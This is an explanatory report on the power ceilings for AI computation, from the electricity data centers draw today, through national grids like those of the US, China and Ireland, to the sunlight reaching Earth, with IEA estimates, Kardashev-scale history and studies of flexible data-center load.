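# Power ceilings for AI computation, from data centers to the sunlight reaching Earth

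## How power turns into computation

The chips that train and run AI models use a little electrical energy for each step of arithmetic, and almost all of that energy leaves the chip as heat. The energy available to AI systems therefore puts an upper limit on how much computing they can do. The question of how much energy AI could have comes up in any compute-bound argument, meaning an argument that AI can or cannot reach some point because of how much computation is available.

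People who make these arguments assume very different ceilings on AI's power supply. Some use the electricity that the world's data centers draw today. Others allow AI a whole national grid, all the world's electricity, or all the energy that humanity uses in any form, and a few go as far as all the sunlight that strikes the Earth. The highest of these ceilings is about three million times the lowest, so two people can agree about chips and algorithms and still reach opposite conclusions.

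This section starts with units because published figures for the ceilings use several kinds, and it is easy to compare two figures that measure different things.

### Power and energy

A watt is a unit of power, the rate at which something uses energy, and equals one joule per second. A watt-hour is the energy a device uses if it draws one watt for an hour. For example, a 2,000-watt electric kettle that runs for six minutes a day uses 200 watt-hours a day, an average of about 8 watts over twenty-four hours. Its nameplate capacity, the most power its maker designed it to draw, is 2,000 watts. Its capacity factor is its average power divided by its nameplate capacity, or about 0.4%.

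A hundred households with the same kettle would together draw about 830 watts on average for boiling water. If a quarter of them make tea during the same break in a football match, their demand jumps to 50,000 watts. This is peak demand, and the local grid needs enough equipment and wiring to meet it, even though it lasts only a few minutes.

Power stations and data centers call for larger units. A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts and a terawatt (TW) is a trillion. A year has 8,760 hours, so using 8,760 terawatt-hours (TWh) in a year means an average power of 1 TW. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) cites an International Energy Agency figure of about 415 TWh for all data centers in 2024, which is an average of 47 GW. *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (Gurses, 2026) gives 1.75 exajoules for 2025. An exajoule is a billion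 billion joules, so this is an average of 55 GW. Together, these figures imply that data centers used about 17% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024.

A company that announces a "1 GW data center" is normally quoting nameplate capacity. If the site runs at 80% of that, it averages 0.8 GW and uses about 7 TWh a year. Generators are also rated by nameplate capacity. A 1 GW solar farm with a capacity factor of 25% averages 0.25 GW, so it would supply less than a third of the electricity this data center needs, even though both are rated at 1 GW. Average power is the better basis for comparing ceilings because the amount of computation done in a year depends on it.

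### From joules to FLOP

The usual unit of AI computation is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as multiplying or adding two numbers that have a decimal point. FLOP/s is a rate, the number of these operations per second. A machine's efficiency is the number of FLOP it performs for each joule of electricity, and since a watt is a joule per second, power times efficiency gives FLOP/s directly. Two corrections complete the formula:

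**computation per second = power × share given to AI × FLOP per joule ÷ PUE**

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data center's total power divided by the power that reaches its computing equipment. Sharma gives a typical range of 1.2 to 1.5, which means that between a sixth and a third of the electricity goes to cooling, power conversion and other overhead. The calculation also includes the share of power given to AI, because most servers do other work, such as streaming video, processing payments and running company software. Sharma puts this share at 5% to 30% of the load for 2024 and treats it as a free parameter because nobody has a good measurement.

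FLOP per joule is the hardest term to estimate, partly because the work in a FLOP depends on the precision of the numbers. Scientific simulations use 64-bit numbers. At that precision, El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, performs 1.81 × 10^18 operations per second on 29.7 megawatts, according to Gurses, or about 6 × 10^10 FLOP per joule. AI models can use much less precise numbers, and arithmetic on them takes less energy. Sharma's list of efficiencies gives Nvidia's B200, an AI chip from 2024, about 4 × 10^12 FLOP per joule with 16-bit numbers and about 2 × 10^13 with 8-bit numbers. Those are the maker's peak figures, which assume the chip never waits for data, though real chips spend a lot of time waiting.

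For present-day AI work, Sharma assumes 10^12 sustained FLOP per joule, a quarter of the B200's 16-bit peak, because real workloads lose energy to memory access, network traffic and idle time. This is a reasoned round number, not a measurement. Sharma says reports from working AI services imply between 10^12 and 10^13, so the figure may be low by as much as a factor of ten. Sharma also counts cooling twice when estimating the world's present AI computation, first as one of the reasons for choosing a figure below the peak and again by dividing by PUE. The resulting error is at most a third, which is small beside the possible factor of ten. The example below avoids it by applying 10^12 only to power that has already reached the computing equipment.

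Suppose a data center draws a steady 1 GW, devotes all of it to AI and has a PUE of 1.3. About 0.77 GW reaches the equipment. At 10^12 FLOP per joule, the site performs 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP/s, or about 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP per day. A PUE of 1.2 would raise the rate to 8.3 × 10^20 FLOP/s, and a PUE of 1.5 would lower it to 6.7 × 10^20 FLOP/s. The 200 watt-hours that the kettle uses in a day would power about 5.5 × 10^17 FLOP at this site, or less than a thousandth of a second of its computation.

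Computation is proportional to power, so a power ceiling ten times higher allows ten times the computation. Two of the other terms in the formula can improve only so far. PUE cannot fall below 1, so a site that starts at 1.5 would gain only 50% by eliminating all its overhead. Raising AI's share of data centers from 5% to 100% would gain a factor of twenty. Only FLOP per joule and power could change by many factors of ten.

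### The ceilings side by side

| Ceiling | Average power | Step up from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers | about 55 GW | |
| World electricity | about 3.3 TW | about 60 times |
| World primary energy | about 20 TW | about 6 times |
| Sunlight striking the Earth | about 173,000 TW | over 8,000 times |

The data center figure is from Gurses, for 2025. For world electricity, Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, put AI at 1.5% of the world's use in 2024, but that share is actually for data centers of every kind. If their 415 TWh was 1.5% of the total, the total was about 27,700 TWh, an average of 3.2 TW. One more year of growth at the 2.9% that Nachtrieb and Smith report for electricity brings the average to about 3.3 TW.

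Primary energy is energy as taken from nature, in coal, oil, gas, uranium, sunlight, wind and water, before conversion losses. Sharma puts the world total at about 620 exajoules a year (20 TW) for 2024, and Gurses puts it at 600 (19 TW) for 2025. Other estimates are as low as 18 TW, depending on the accounting method. For sunlight, Nachtrieb and Smith multiply the Sun's output by the fraction that the Earth's disk intercepts, less than one part in two billion, and get about 5.47 million exajoules a year, or 173,000 TW.

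National grids would fall between data centers and world electricity, but the table has no row for them because they vary so much. Sharma compares the energy use of the world's data centers to that of a medium-sized country, so many small countries' grids average well under 55 GW, while the few largest grids each carry a substantial fraction of the world total.

The ceilings are very unevenly spaced. Humanity's primary energy use is about 360 times the power used by today's data centers, and the sunlight reaching Earth is more than 8,000 times primary energy use. On a logarithmic scale, well over half of the range lies between those last two. Precision therefore matters much more at the lower end. Whether primary energy use is 18 or 20 TW makes no difference to an argument about sunlight, but overestimating world electricity by a factor of six would put it at about the level of primary energy.

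The rows also measure different kinds of power. Data centers and world electricity are amounts of electricity, whereas primary energy includes the energy in unburned fuel, much of which power stations lose when they burn it. Gurses estimates that delivering one unit of electricity took 2.3 units of primary energy in 2025. On that basis, the 55 GW used by data centers required about 130 GW of primary energy, or 0.7% of humanity's total. Sharma puts the data-center share at 0.24%. Growth between 2024 and 2025 explains only a small part of the difference. Most of it arises because Sharma divides electricity by primary energy without converting one into the other.

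### Where the habit of ranking by energy comes from

The method dates to 1964, when the Soviet astrophysicist Nikolai Kardashev published a five-page paper about radio signals from extraterrestrials. He wanted to know how much information a civilization could send across interstellar distances. As Gurses describes it, Kardashev divided the power that would arrive from a distant transmitter by the energy needed to get one bit through the noise. The formula for AI is the same, with FLOP in place of bits. Kardashev's three types of civilization were rough sizes for the transmitter's power supply, chosen so that readers could picture them. In Space.com's *The Kardashev scale*, Valentin Ivanov, an astronomer at the European Southern Observatory, said he was "almost tempted to say it's a publicity stunt".

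Ćirković (2016), in a review of the scale's history, reprints Kardashev's definitions. Type I has a "technological level close to the level presently attained on the earth" and uses 4 × 10^19 ergs per second, or 4 × 10^12 watts (4 TW). Type II harnesses the output of its star, 4 × 10^26 watts, and Type III the output of a galaxy, 4 × 10^37 watts. Type I therefore described humanity in 1964, and the world now uses about five times as much power. Kardashev calculated that a civilization whose energy use grew 1% a year would reach Type II in 3,200 years. Nachtrieb and Smith note that energy use has grown by about 2.1% a year since 1964.

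The American astronomer Carl Sagan, in *The Cosmic Connection* (1973), kept the types but changed the power levels that define them. He defined Type I as a civilization that can put the equivalent of the Earth's entire power output at the time into communication. Humanity had not reached that level because it spent its power on heating, transport and other uses. He also proposed decimal steps, with Type 1.0 at 10^16 watts, Type 1.1 at 10^17 and so on, and placed the civilization of his day at "something like Type 0.7".

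Sagan's rating of Earth as Type 0.7 is inconsistent with the power output he gives in the same passage, 10^15 or 10^16 watts. Under the formula that later writers use, K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10 with P in watts, that output would make Earth Type 0.9 or 1.0, while Type 0.7 corresponds to 10^13 watts. The lower figure is plausible, since Kardashev had put the world's power use at 4 TW nine years earlier. Today's 20 TW (K = 0.73) is still 50 to 500 times below the output Sagan stated, so the 0.7 is probably right and the stated output a mistake. Sharma credits the formula to Sagan, but Sagan's chapter contains no equation. A few lines later, Sagan suggests also ranking civilizations by the information they store.

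Kardashev and Sagan both set Type I below the power of the sunlight that strikes the Earth. Kardashev's 4 TW is about a 43,000th of it, and Sagan's 10^16 watts, or 10,000 TW, is about a seventeenth. Sagan's chapter does not mention sunlight in its definition. Gurses traces the sunlight definition to later writers, the earliest known in 1994. Loose readings of Kardashev are common, and Centauri Dreams' *What Kardashev Really Said* (2014) criticizes writers who project their own preoccupations onto his types and pay little attention to his words.

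The same confusion appears in recent papers on energy and AI. Sharma attributes to Kardashev a Type I that "commands the energy striking a planet from its parent star", at about 10^16 watts. That description is not Kardashev's, and it does not match the number, which is Sagan's. Nachtrieb and Smith also cite Kardashev's 1964 paper, for a Type I that harnesses all the energy resources of its home planet. This definition is close to what Ćirković calls the conventional reading, and it includes no number.

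Sharma's slip about the 1964 classification matters because Sharma calculates with it. At 10^12 FLOP per joule, with no deduction for PUE, Sharma's Type I civilization could perform 10^28 FLOP/s, about 500 times what today's entire energy supply would allow. The same calculation would give 1.7 × 10^29 FLOP/s if Type I meant all the sunlight that strikes the Earth. With Kardashev's own 4 TW, it would give 4 × 10^24 FLOP/s, which is less than today's energy supply would allow.

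## Electricity used by data centers now

The lowest ceiling is about 55 GW, the average power that the world's data centers drew in 2025. No meter covers all of them, so every such figure is an estimate. Most writers use estimates from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental organization that collects energy statistics. The 55 GW comes from Gurses's figure of 1.75 exajoules (486 TWh), which is almost certainly the IEA's 2025 figure converted to exajoules.

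The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* (April 2025) estimated that data centers used about 415 TWh in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, after their use had grown about 12% a year for five years. A second IEA report, in April 2026, put their use in 2025 at 485 TWh. That was 1.7% of the 28,600 TWh the world consumed that year, a total given in the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*. Data centers' use grew 17% in 2025, while all electricity use grew 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*.

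| Year | Electricity used by data centers | Average power | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 415 TWh | 47 GW | IEA estimate, April 2025 |
| 2025 | 485 TWh | 55 GW | IEA estimate, April 2026 |
| 2030 | 950 TWh | 108 GW | IEA central projection, April 2026 |
| 2030 | 1,000 TWh | 114 GW | IEA *World Energy Outlook*, November 2026 |

The 950 TWh figure for 2030 is the Base Case of the April report. The 1,000 TWh figure comes from the Stated Policies Scenario in the agency's annual Outlook. That scenario projects energy use from the policies governments have adopted or proposed. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) reports the figure as "roughly" 1,000 TWh, so the 5% difference is too small to show that the agency revised its projection.

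The IEA's Base Case projection for data centers' electricity use in 2030 is 950 TWh, up from 945 TWh in its April 2025 projection. Since then, the five largest technology companies have raised their capital spending past $400 billion a year, and the IEA expects another 75% increase in 2026. The agency barely changed its projection because shortages of memory chips, transformers and grid connections also worsened. To reach 950 TWh, data centers' use has to grow about 14% a year from 2025, which is slower than it grew that year.

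Projections vary much more after 2030. In the Base Case of its 2025 report, the IEA projects that data centers will use about 1,200 TWh in 2035. If AI adoption is slow and local bottlenecks delay construction, use levels off at around 700 TWh. With better efficiency and the same demand for services, it reaches about 970 TWh. With faster adoption and easier supply chains, it passes 1,700 TWh, an average of 194 GW. That would be about 6% of the electricity the world uses today.

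### How the estimates work

The IEA's model starts from server shipments. Market researchers track how many servers manufacturers sell each year, and several years of sales, less the machines that owners have retired, give the number in use. In outline, the rest is multiplication:

**electricity per year = servers in use × rated power × utilization × PUE × 8,760 hours**

Utilization here means the average power a server draws as a fraction of its rating. A site with 100,000 AI servers rated at 10 kW each has a total server rating of 1 GW. At 60% utilization and a PUE of 1.3, the site draws 0.78 GW and uses 6.8 TWh a year. At 50% utilization it would use 5.7 TWh, and at 70% it would use 8.0 TWh. Analysts can count servers fairly well, but few operators publish their utilization, so it is a large source of error.

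According to the IEA, servers take about 60% of a modern data center's electricity on average, storage about 5% and networking up to 5%. Computing equipment therefore gets about 70%, which corresponds to a PUE of about 1.4. PUE varies between sites. Cooling takes about 7% of the electricity at the most efficient sites of the big cloud companies and over 30% at less efficient sites that businesses run for themselves.

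Company reports provide a partial check on the IEA's total for 2024. Amazon's cloud division, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together used about 110 TWh that year, roughly a quarter of the total. This figure is partly an estimate, because the IEA had to estimate Amazon's electricity use from the water data the company reported.

Another approach would be to count what people do with AI and multiply by the energy per task, but this gives far too low a total. The IEA calculates that if simple AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centers use. But a request for video, or for an AI agent to carry out a task in many steps, can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text answer, and no one has comprehensive statistics on how often people make each kind of request. Training new models uses additional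 electricity. Counting servers avoids these problems because it includes the electricity they use for any kind of work.

Shipment figures do not show where or when new servers go, so the IEA also uses satellite images to follow the construction of large AI sites. Analysts can infer how much power a site could take from the buildings, cooling equipment and power connections in an image, but they cannot see how many servers are running inside. Sources also differ on what has grown eighteenfold since 2020. TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı* and Rediff's *AI Boom Could Push Data Centre Carbon Emissions Up 70 per cent* report that figure for shipments of AI servers, while Asianet Newsable (2026) reports it for the number in use.

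In *Electricity Demand for Data Centers to Grow 16% in 2025 and Double by 2030*, published in November 2025, the market-research company Gartner estimated that data centers would use 448 TWh in 2025, 8% below the IEA's figure, and 980 TWh in 2030, slightly above the IEA's April projection. The two organizations give almost the same growth for 2025, 16% and 17%, so Gartner must have started from a lower total for 2024, about 386 TWh. Their totals probably differ because they make different assumptions about utilization, overhead, and whether to count places such as server rooms in ordinary offices as data centers. Gartner counts server sales as part of its business, so the two estimates probably share some raw data, and their closeness is weaker evidence than two separate measurements would be. An uncertainty of 10% either way seems reasonable for the total.

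### AI's share

All the figures so far cover every kind of computing, but Nachtrieb and Smith, among others, take the 1.5% for 2024 as AI's share alone. The mistake is easy to make because the IEA published the number in the chapter *Energy demand from AI* of its report *Energy and AI*.

According to the IEA's April 2026 report, electricity use by AI-focused data centers grew 50% in 2025, compared with 17% for all data centers. AI-focused data centers have large numbers of accelerators, which are chips such as GPUs that do many calculations in parallel.

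AI-focused data centers used roughly 140 to 155 TWh in 2025, an estimate based on IEA projections. That is an average of 16 to 18 GW, or about 30% of data centers' electricity and 0.5% of the world's. The IEA expects these sites to use about 465 TWh in 2030. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026), a presentation by an IEA analyst, shows their use tripling between 2025 and 2030 while that of conventional sites grows 40%. Dividing 465 by three gives 155 TWh for 2025. The lower figure comes from the conventional sites, which would use the other 485 of the 950 TWh projected for all data centers in 2030. Growth of 40% means they used about 346 TWh in 2025, and subtracting that from the 2025 total for all data centers leaves about 139 TWh for AI.

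Removing the 50% growth in 2025 puts AI sites' use in 2024 at about 93 to 103 TWh, or 22% to 25% of that year's data center total. This is in the upper part of Sharma's range of 5% to 30%. By this estimate, AI sites account for about 50 of the 70 TWh that data centers added in 2025, and the rest of the industry grew by only 6% or 7%.

An estimate by site only approximates AI's own electricity use, because some AI work runs in conventional data centers and AI-focused sites also store files and do other jobs. Gartner counted servers instead and got a lower number, 93 TWh for AI-optimized servers in 2025, or 21% of its total. Much of the gap comes from cooling and other overhead, which Gartner's figure leaves out. With a PUE between 1.2 and 1.5, those servers would account for 112 to 140 TWh. The same difference in counting helps explain why two IEA projections look inconsistent. In 2025 the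 IEA expected accelerated servers to cause almost half of the growth in data centers' electricity use by 2030. The 2026 Outlook, as Asianet Newsable reports, attributes about 75% of the growth to AI-optimized sites, including their cooling, storage and networking.

For an argument about limits on compute, counting all data center electricity as AI's is a larger error than any of these. It overstates AI's electricity use in 2025 by a factor of a little over three, equivalent to about three years of growth at that year's rate. It also understates how much room AI has to grow, since two-thirds of the electricity data centers already use goes to something else.

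The IEA projects that electricity use at AI-focused data centers will triple in five years, which means growing about 25% a year. It therefore expects the 50% growth rate to halve almost immediately. If that rate continued until 2030, these sites would use around 1,100 TWh, more than the IEA projects for all data centers combined. The IEA expects growth to slow because chips and power equipment are in short supply, and it says there could be more upside after 2030 as suppliers catch up. If the shortages end sooner, electricity use in 2030 could be much higher than projected.

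### Installed capacity and average draw

The 2026 Outlook also gives the capacity of the world's data centers as about 120 GW, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*. About 80% of that capacity is in China, the United States and the European Union. The 120 GW figure is more than twice the 55 GW average, but they can both be right because one is capacity and the other is average use.

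Part of the gap arises because the 55 GW is an average over 2025, while the 120 GW is for late 2026. If data centers' use kept growing at 17% a year, their average draw would have reached about 69 GW by November 2026, a little under 60% of capacity.

The remainder is mostly unused capacity. The IEA says operators fill their data centers gradually and often start with a larger grid connection than they need. A new building may count in full toward capacity on the day it opens but take a year or more to fill with servers. Servers also rarely run at their rated power. The load from AI work can swing by more than half of its rated capacity within a second, so a site needs room for peaks well above its average. If the 120 GW covers only the computing equipment, not cooling, the equipment's capacity factor is even lower, about 40%.

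Installed capacity is therefore a poor substitute for average power. Running 120 GW all year would take about 1,050 TWh, more than the 1,000 TWh the IEA expects data centers to use in 2030. The agency expects capacity to grow from 120 GW to 240 GW by the end of the decade, but 1,000 TWh a year is an average of only 114 GW, which implies that much of the capacity will stay idle. For the industry as a whole, halving an announced capacity gives a fair first guess at average draw, though a site built for AI and in constant use could run much closer to full capacity.

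### The largest sites

In September 2026 the largest AI data center in operation was Colossus 2, which belongs to Elon Musk's company xAI. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, from the research organization Epoch AI, puts its capacity at about 946 MW. At full power all year, the site would use about 8.3 TWh, or 1.7% of what all data centers used in 2025.

The IEA tracks 93 purpose-built AI data centers by satellite. Their combined capacity rose from under 2 GW in September 2024 to 17 GW in September 2026, and TechRadar's *Power demands at AI data centers set to double by 2030* reports that they could need about 50 GW when complete. The average per site would then rise from about 180 MW to 540 MW, more than half the present size of Colossus 2. Asianet Newsable calls the 17 GW "inferred potential capacity", meaning the most the sites could draw if fully equipped.

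Most AI computing in 2025 took place outside these largest data centers, at smaller sites or at sites that the list leaves out. If the capacity of the largest grew at a steady rate over the two years, it was between 4 and 5 GW in the middle of 2025. Even at full power, they would have used less than a third of the 16 to 18 GW that AI-focused data centers drew on average that year.

AI accounts for about three-quarters, or 90 GW, of the 120 GW of growth that the IEA expects by 2030. If owners finish the remaining 33 GW at the 93 listed sites by then, those sites will account for more than a third of AI's growth. The sites are also close to other users of electricity. According to Kauf, 19 of the 21 large AI data centers under construction in the United States are within 65 km of a city of at least 100,000 people.

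### How long the ceiling lasts

According to the IEA, a data center can be operating two to three years after a company decides to build it. The 55 GW that data centers use now therefore limits AI only over that period. Any argument that it will still limit AI in 2030 needs a reason why building would stop. Three years of growth at the 2025 rate would raise data centers' average draw by 60% and more than triple the draw of AI-focused sites.

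AI could also take over capacity that other computing now uses, but this would be slow. According to the IEA, the power density of AI servers rose elevenfold between 2020 and 2025 and will rise another fourfold by 2027. By then a rack the size of a large refrigerator could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households and give off as much heat as 30 gas boilers. Few older data centers have the wiring or cooling for such racks, so their owners would have to rebuild much of the inside. People would also still need other computing, such as email and bank payments.

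Over the next two to three years, the supply of chips may limit AI more than the supply of buildings. AI accelerators need a special kind of fast memory, and the IEA expects a shortage of it to last until at least the end of 2027. Analysts the IEA cites think current production can support at most about 25 GW of new AI servers a year until then. The 90 GW of AI capacity that the IEA expects by 2030 comes to about 22 GW a year, close to that limit.

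New memory factories take about two years to build. Once they open, companies will be able to fill new data centers faster, if the sites can get power. In many places, connecting to the grid already takes five to ten years, several times longer than building the data center.

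## National power grids

If a national grid is the ceiling, AI can use at most all the electricity that one country generates. The world's data centers averaged 55 GW in 2025. Of the two countries with the largest grids, the United States generated about nine times that average, and China used about 21 times that average.

### The United States and China

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
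| Electricity in 2025 | 4,429 TWh | 10,368 TWh |
| Average power | 506 GW | 1,184 GW |
| Growth in average power in 2025 | about 14 GW | about 56 GW |
| Peak demand | about 777 GW | over 1,340 GW |
| Installed capacity, end of 2025 | 1,281 GW | 3,890 GW |
| Net capacity added in 2025 | about 40 GW | about 540 GW |
| Data centers' share of electricity, 2024 | about 4% | about 1% |

The US electricity and capacity totals are from the US Energy Information Administration's (EIA) *Electricity generation, capacity, and sales in the United States*. The electricity total covers plants of at least 1 MW and excludes about 93 TWh generated by rooftop panels and other small solar systems. For China, S&P Global's *China's 2025 power consumption tops 10 trillion kWh for first time* (2026) reports the National Energy Administration's figure. It counts electricity used rather than generated, but the difference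 is too small to affect the comparison.

The US peak comes from *Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025), a Duke University study of spare grid capacity. The figure for China is a lower bound on its peak. Sxcoal's *China's 2025 energy supply reaps best results of the 14th FYP, NEA* reports that the country used more than 1,000 TWh in each of July and August 2025. That is an average of over 1,340 GW, so peak demand must have been higher.

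China's lead over the US appears larger in new capacity than in new electricity use. China's total capacity grew 16.1% in 2025, according to Mysteel's *China's installed solar power capacity up 35.4% to 1.20 billion kilowatts* (2026), which works out to about 540 GW. That is about 13 times the net US gain and more than 40% of the entire US fleet. About 314 GW of it is solar, which on average produces a much smaller fraction of its capacity than coal or nuclear plants do. China's electricity use rose 5%, according to Xinhua's *China's power consumption hits 10-trln-kWh milestone in 2025* (2026), or by an average of about 56 GW. That is four times the US increase and as much power as all the world's data centers use.

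US electricity generation was roughly flat from the mid-2000s to the early 2020s, then rose 2.8% to a record in 2025, according to Enerdata's *US electricity generation hits new record at 4,430 TWh in 2025* (2026). Construction is also speeding up. New generators added 50.5 GW in 2024, according to EIA's *What's New for the Electric Power Annual 2024*, and pv magazine's *Solar and wind reach record 17% of US power generation* (2026) reports that developers plan to add 86 GW in 2026. Utility Dive reports that the 2026 additions are expected to be 51% solar and 28% batteries. Batteries only store electricity that other plants generate, and 44 GW of solar with a capacity factor of 25% averages 11 GW. Even if the remaining 18 GW ran without a break, the 86 GW would average less than 30 GW.

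### Data centers' share of national electricity

The IEA's 2025 report estimated that the world's data centers used 415 TWh of electricity in 2024. The United States accounted for 45% of that, or about 187 TWh, and China for 25%, or about 104 TWh. These amounts were about 4.3% of US electricity and 1.1% of China's. The figures include all data centers, and AI-focused sites account for only about a quarter of the world total.

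The share is much higher in Ireland, where data centers used 7,663 GWh in 2025, or 23% of metered electricity, according to the Central Statistics Office (CSO). In 2015 they used 5%. Their growth accounts for 77% of the increase in metered use over those ten years. The CSO's figures are better than most countries' because they come from electricity meters instead of estimates based on server sales, though the CSO still has to identify which customers are data centers.

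The Irish grid is small. Its metered customers use an average of 3.8 GW, and data centers account for 23% of that, or about 0.9 GW. Colossus 2, xAI's 946 MW site, would use more than that at full power. If Ireland's data centers doubled their power use and other demand stayed the same, their share would rise to almost 38%.

Ireland shows that a modern grid can run with data centers taking nearly a quarter of its electricity. The US share in 2024 was close to Ireland's in 2015, and 23% of US generation in 2025 would be about 116 GW. But the average power used by Ireland's data centers grew by only about 0.7 GW over ten years, and the United States would have to add more than a hundred times as much to reach the same share.

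### Why AI cannot take the annual total

Homes, factories and offices already use nearly all the electricity on a grid, so AI can use more only if others use less or power stations generate more. US plants could generate more, since they ran at about 40% of their combined capacity in 2025, but there are several obstacles.

A grid must be able to meet its peak demand, and a data center that runs around the clock adds as much to the peak as to the average. Grid planners also require a reserve above the expected peak, in case plants fail or the weather is worse than forecast. *Shift or curtail?* (2026), a modeling study, uses a reserve of 20% for PJM, the largest US grid operator. With that reserve, a new 1 GW data center needs about 1.2 GW of new capacity unless the region has capacity to spare.

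The US generating fleet of 1,281 GW is 65% larger than the 777 GW peak demand, but much of the surplus is solar farms, wind farms and batteries. Solar farms produce nothing after sunset, when demand is often still high, and most batteries run down in a few hours.

Power also has to reach the site. China Services Info's *China records historic green power shift* puts the capacity of the lines that carry electricity from western to eastern China at 340 GW, at most about a quarter of the country's peak demand. Demand in the eastern and coastal centers is growing by about 80 GW a year. A new solar farm in the western desert therefore does little for a data center near Shanghai unless the lines have room for its output.

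Building the missing equipment takes years.

| What a new site may need | Lead time | Date of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection for a large user | up to 7–10 years at some US utilities | 2024 |
| Large transformers | 2–5 years | 2024 |
| High-voltage circuit breakers | about 3 years, and up to 5.5 at one federal power agency | 2023–2024 |
| Efficient gas power plant | about 2 years to build | 2024 |
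| Large nuclear plant | about 10 years | 2024 |

Norris and colleagues collected the figures for connections, transformers and circuit breakers. In 2020, transformers took less than a year to arrive, and their price has since risen 80%. The figures for power plants come from *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, an essay series that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. His two-year figure for a gas plant excludes any wait for turbines. *Siting and Curtailment Depth Limit the Grid Headroom* (Johnson, Blanford and Bistline, 2026) describes lead times of several years for generating equipment.

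A developer can order a transformer while waiting for a grid connection, so the waits overlap. The longest wait determines when the site can start, and in many places that is the wait for the grid connection.

### Spare capacity outside peak hours

Planners size a grid for its peak demand, so much of it is idle the rest of the time. A data center could use this spare capacity without adding to the peak if it cut its consumption during the few hours when the grid is under strain. Norris and colleagues estimated how much new demand of this kind the US grid could serve.

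One study used hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 for 22 grid areas covering 95% of US peak demand. It took each area's highest summer and winter peaks over those nine years as the most the grid could serve in each season. It then added a constant new load to every hour and counted any demand above the limit as curtailment, meaning electricity the new load would have to give up.

Suppose a grid that can supply at most 100 GW adds 10 GW of data centers, which run at full power whenever other demand is below 90 GW. If other demand exceeds 90 GW for 60 hours a year, by 3 GW on average, the data centers lose 180 GWh a year, about 0.2% of the 87,600 GWh they would use at full power all year.

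Norris and colleagues found that US grids could take on 76 GW of new load if that load gave up 0.25% of its electricity, 98 GW at 0.5% and 126 GW at 1%. At 0.5%, PJM had the most room, with 18 GW, and the grid that covers most of Texas had 10 GW. The cuts would affect an average of 85 hours a year at 0.25% and 177 hours at 0.5%, and in nearly 90% of those hours the new load would keep at least half its power.

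The study leaves out transmission lines inside each area, which could overload even when there are enough power plants, and how quickly plants can change their output. Norris and colleagues say that for these reasons their results are not an accurate estimate of how much load the grid could add. Later summaries have been less careful. The Nicholas Institute (2026), the Duke center that published the study, described it as showing that the grid could take nearly 100 GW "with minimal impacts".

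The most detailed reply is from Johnson and colleagues, two of whom work at the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which gets much of its funding from electric utilities. They used a model that calculates which plants run each hour in each of 16 US regions, given the power plants and batteries of 2024. It also calculates where to put the new load so that it needs the fewest cuts.

| Study | New load | Electricity given up | Hours a year with any cut | Hours a year with a cut of more than half |
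|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norris and colleagues | 76 GW | 0.25% | 85 | 12 |
| Johnson and colleagues | 75 GW | 0.2% | 62 | 11 |
| Norris and colleagues | 98 GW | 0.5% | 177 | 22 |
| Johnson and colleagues | 100 GW | 0.5% | 146 | 26 |
| Norris and colleagues | 126 GW | 1.0% | 366 | 43 |
| Johnson and colleagues | 125 GW | 0.9% | 275 | 50 |

The two studies agree surprisingly well, given their different methods. Johnson and colleagues nevertheless conclude that about 50 GW is practical, half of what supporters of flexible data centers claim. They object mainly to the depth of the cuts. With 50 GW of new load, data centers in 14 of their 16 regions must cut their power use by more than 90% in at least one hour. The best demonstration they cite is a 25% cut for three hours at one AI data center.

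This objection depends partly on Johnson and colleagues' assumption that every region had exactly the reserve it needed in 2024. Under that assumption, there is no room for new load in the tightest hour of the year, so any new load has to shut down almost completely unless batteries can help. They say their simplifications all make the headroom look larger, but this one can make it look smaller, because their method doesn't count capacity beyond a region's required reserve. Norris and colleagues used the highest peak in nine years as the limit, so in most years there is some room even in the tightest hour.

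The 50 GW figure is also a judgment, since the results don't suddenly get worse at that point. Seven regions already need a cut of more than 90% when the new load is 25 GW, and 15 need one at 100 GW. Data centers do have to cut back more often and for longer as the load grows. At 50 GW no region needs cuts in more than 20 hours a year, and no cut lasts longer than eight hours. At 100 GW the average is 146 hours, and the longest cut in one region lasts 43 hours.

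Flexible data centers would reduce the need for new power plants but not eliminate it. *Shift or curtail?* counts each gigawatt of flexible data-center load as only half a gigawatt toward the capacity PJM needs, compared with 0.91 gigawatts for ordinary customers who agree to cut back. The one-half figure is a model input, not a measurement. In a second Duke study, described in Latitude Media's *The long term grid impacts of data center flexibility*, utilities would build up to 15% less new gas capacity over the next five to ten years, or about 12 GW less, if data centers disconnected during the most expensive 1% or 2% of hours.

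### What flexibility costs

In Energy Central's *Can data centers flex their demand?*, the economist Severin Borenstein would ask data center operators whether they would ever turn off their AI servers, since they know what a few hours of computing are worth to them. Many people assume they never would because the servers are so expensive. Evolved Energy Research's *From Firm Load to Flexible Resource* points out that someone has to pay for this flexibility, whether operators, utilities or their customers.

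Many operators would probably do better to accept power cuts than to wait for a connection without them. Giving up 0.25% of a year's electricity equals losing 22 hours at full power, while a one-year delay in connection loses 8,760 hours, as much as 400 years of such cuts. The real advantage is smaller, because chips waiting for one site could run at another, and a sudden shutdown may also waste work in progress. But these effects would have to be very large to make waiting a year the better choice.

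Operators can also keep computing during a cut by running their own generators. Most data centers have diesel generators for blackouts, though air-pollution rules limit how long they can run. Johnson and colleagues point out that buying new generators to run a few hours a year is expensive per unit of electricity and uses the same scarce equipment that utilities need. But a site that needs backup generators anyway pays little extra to run them during cuts.

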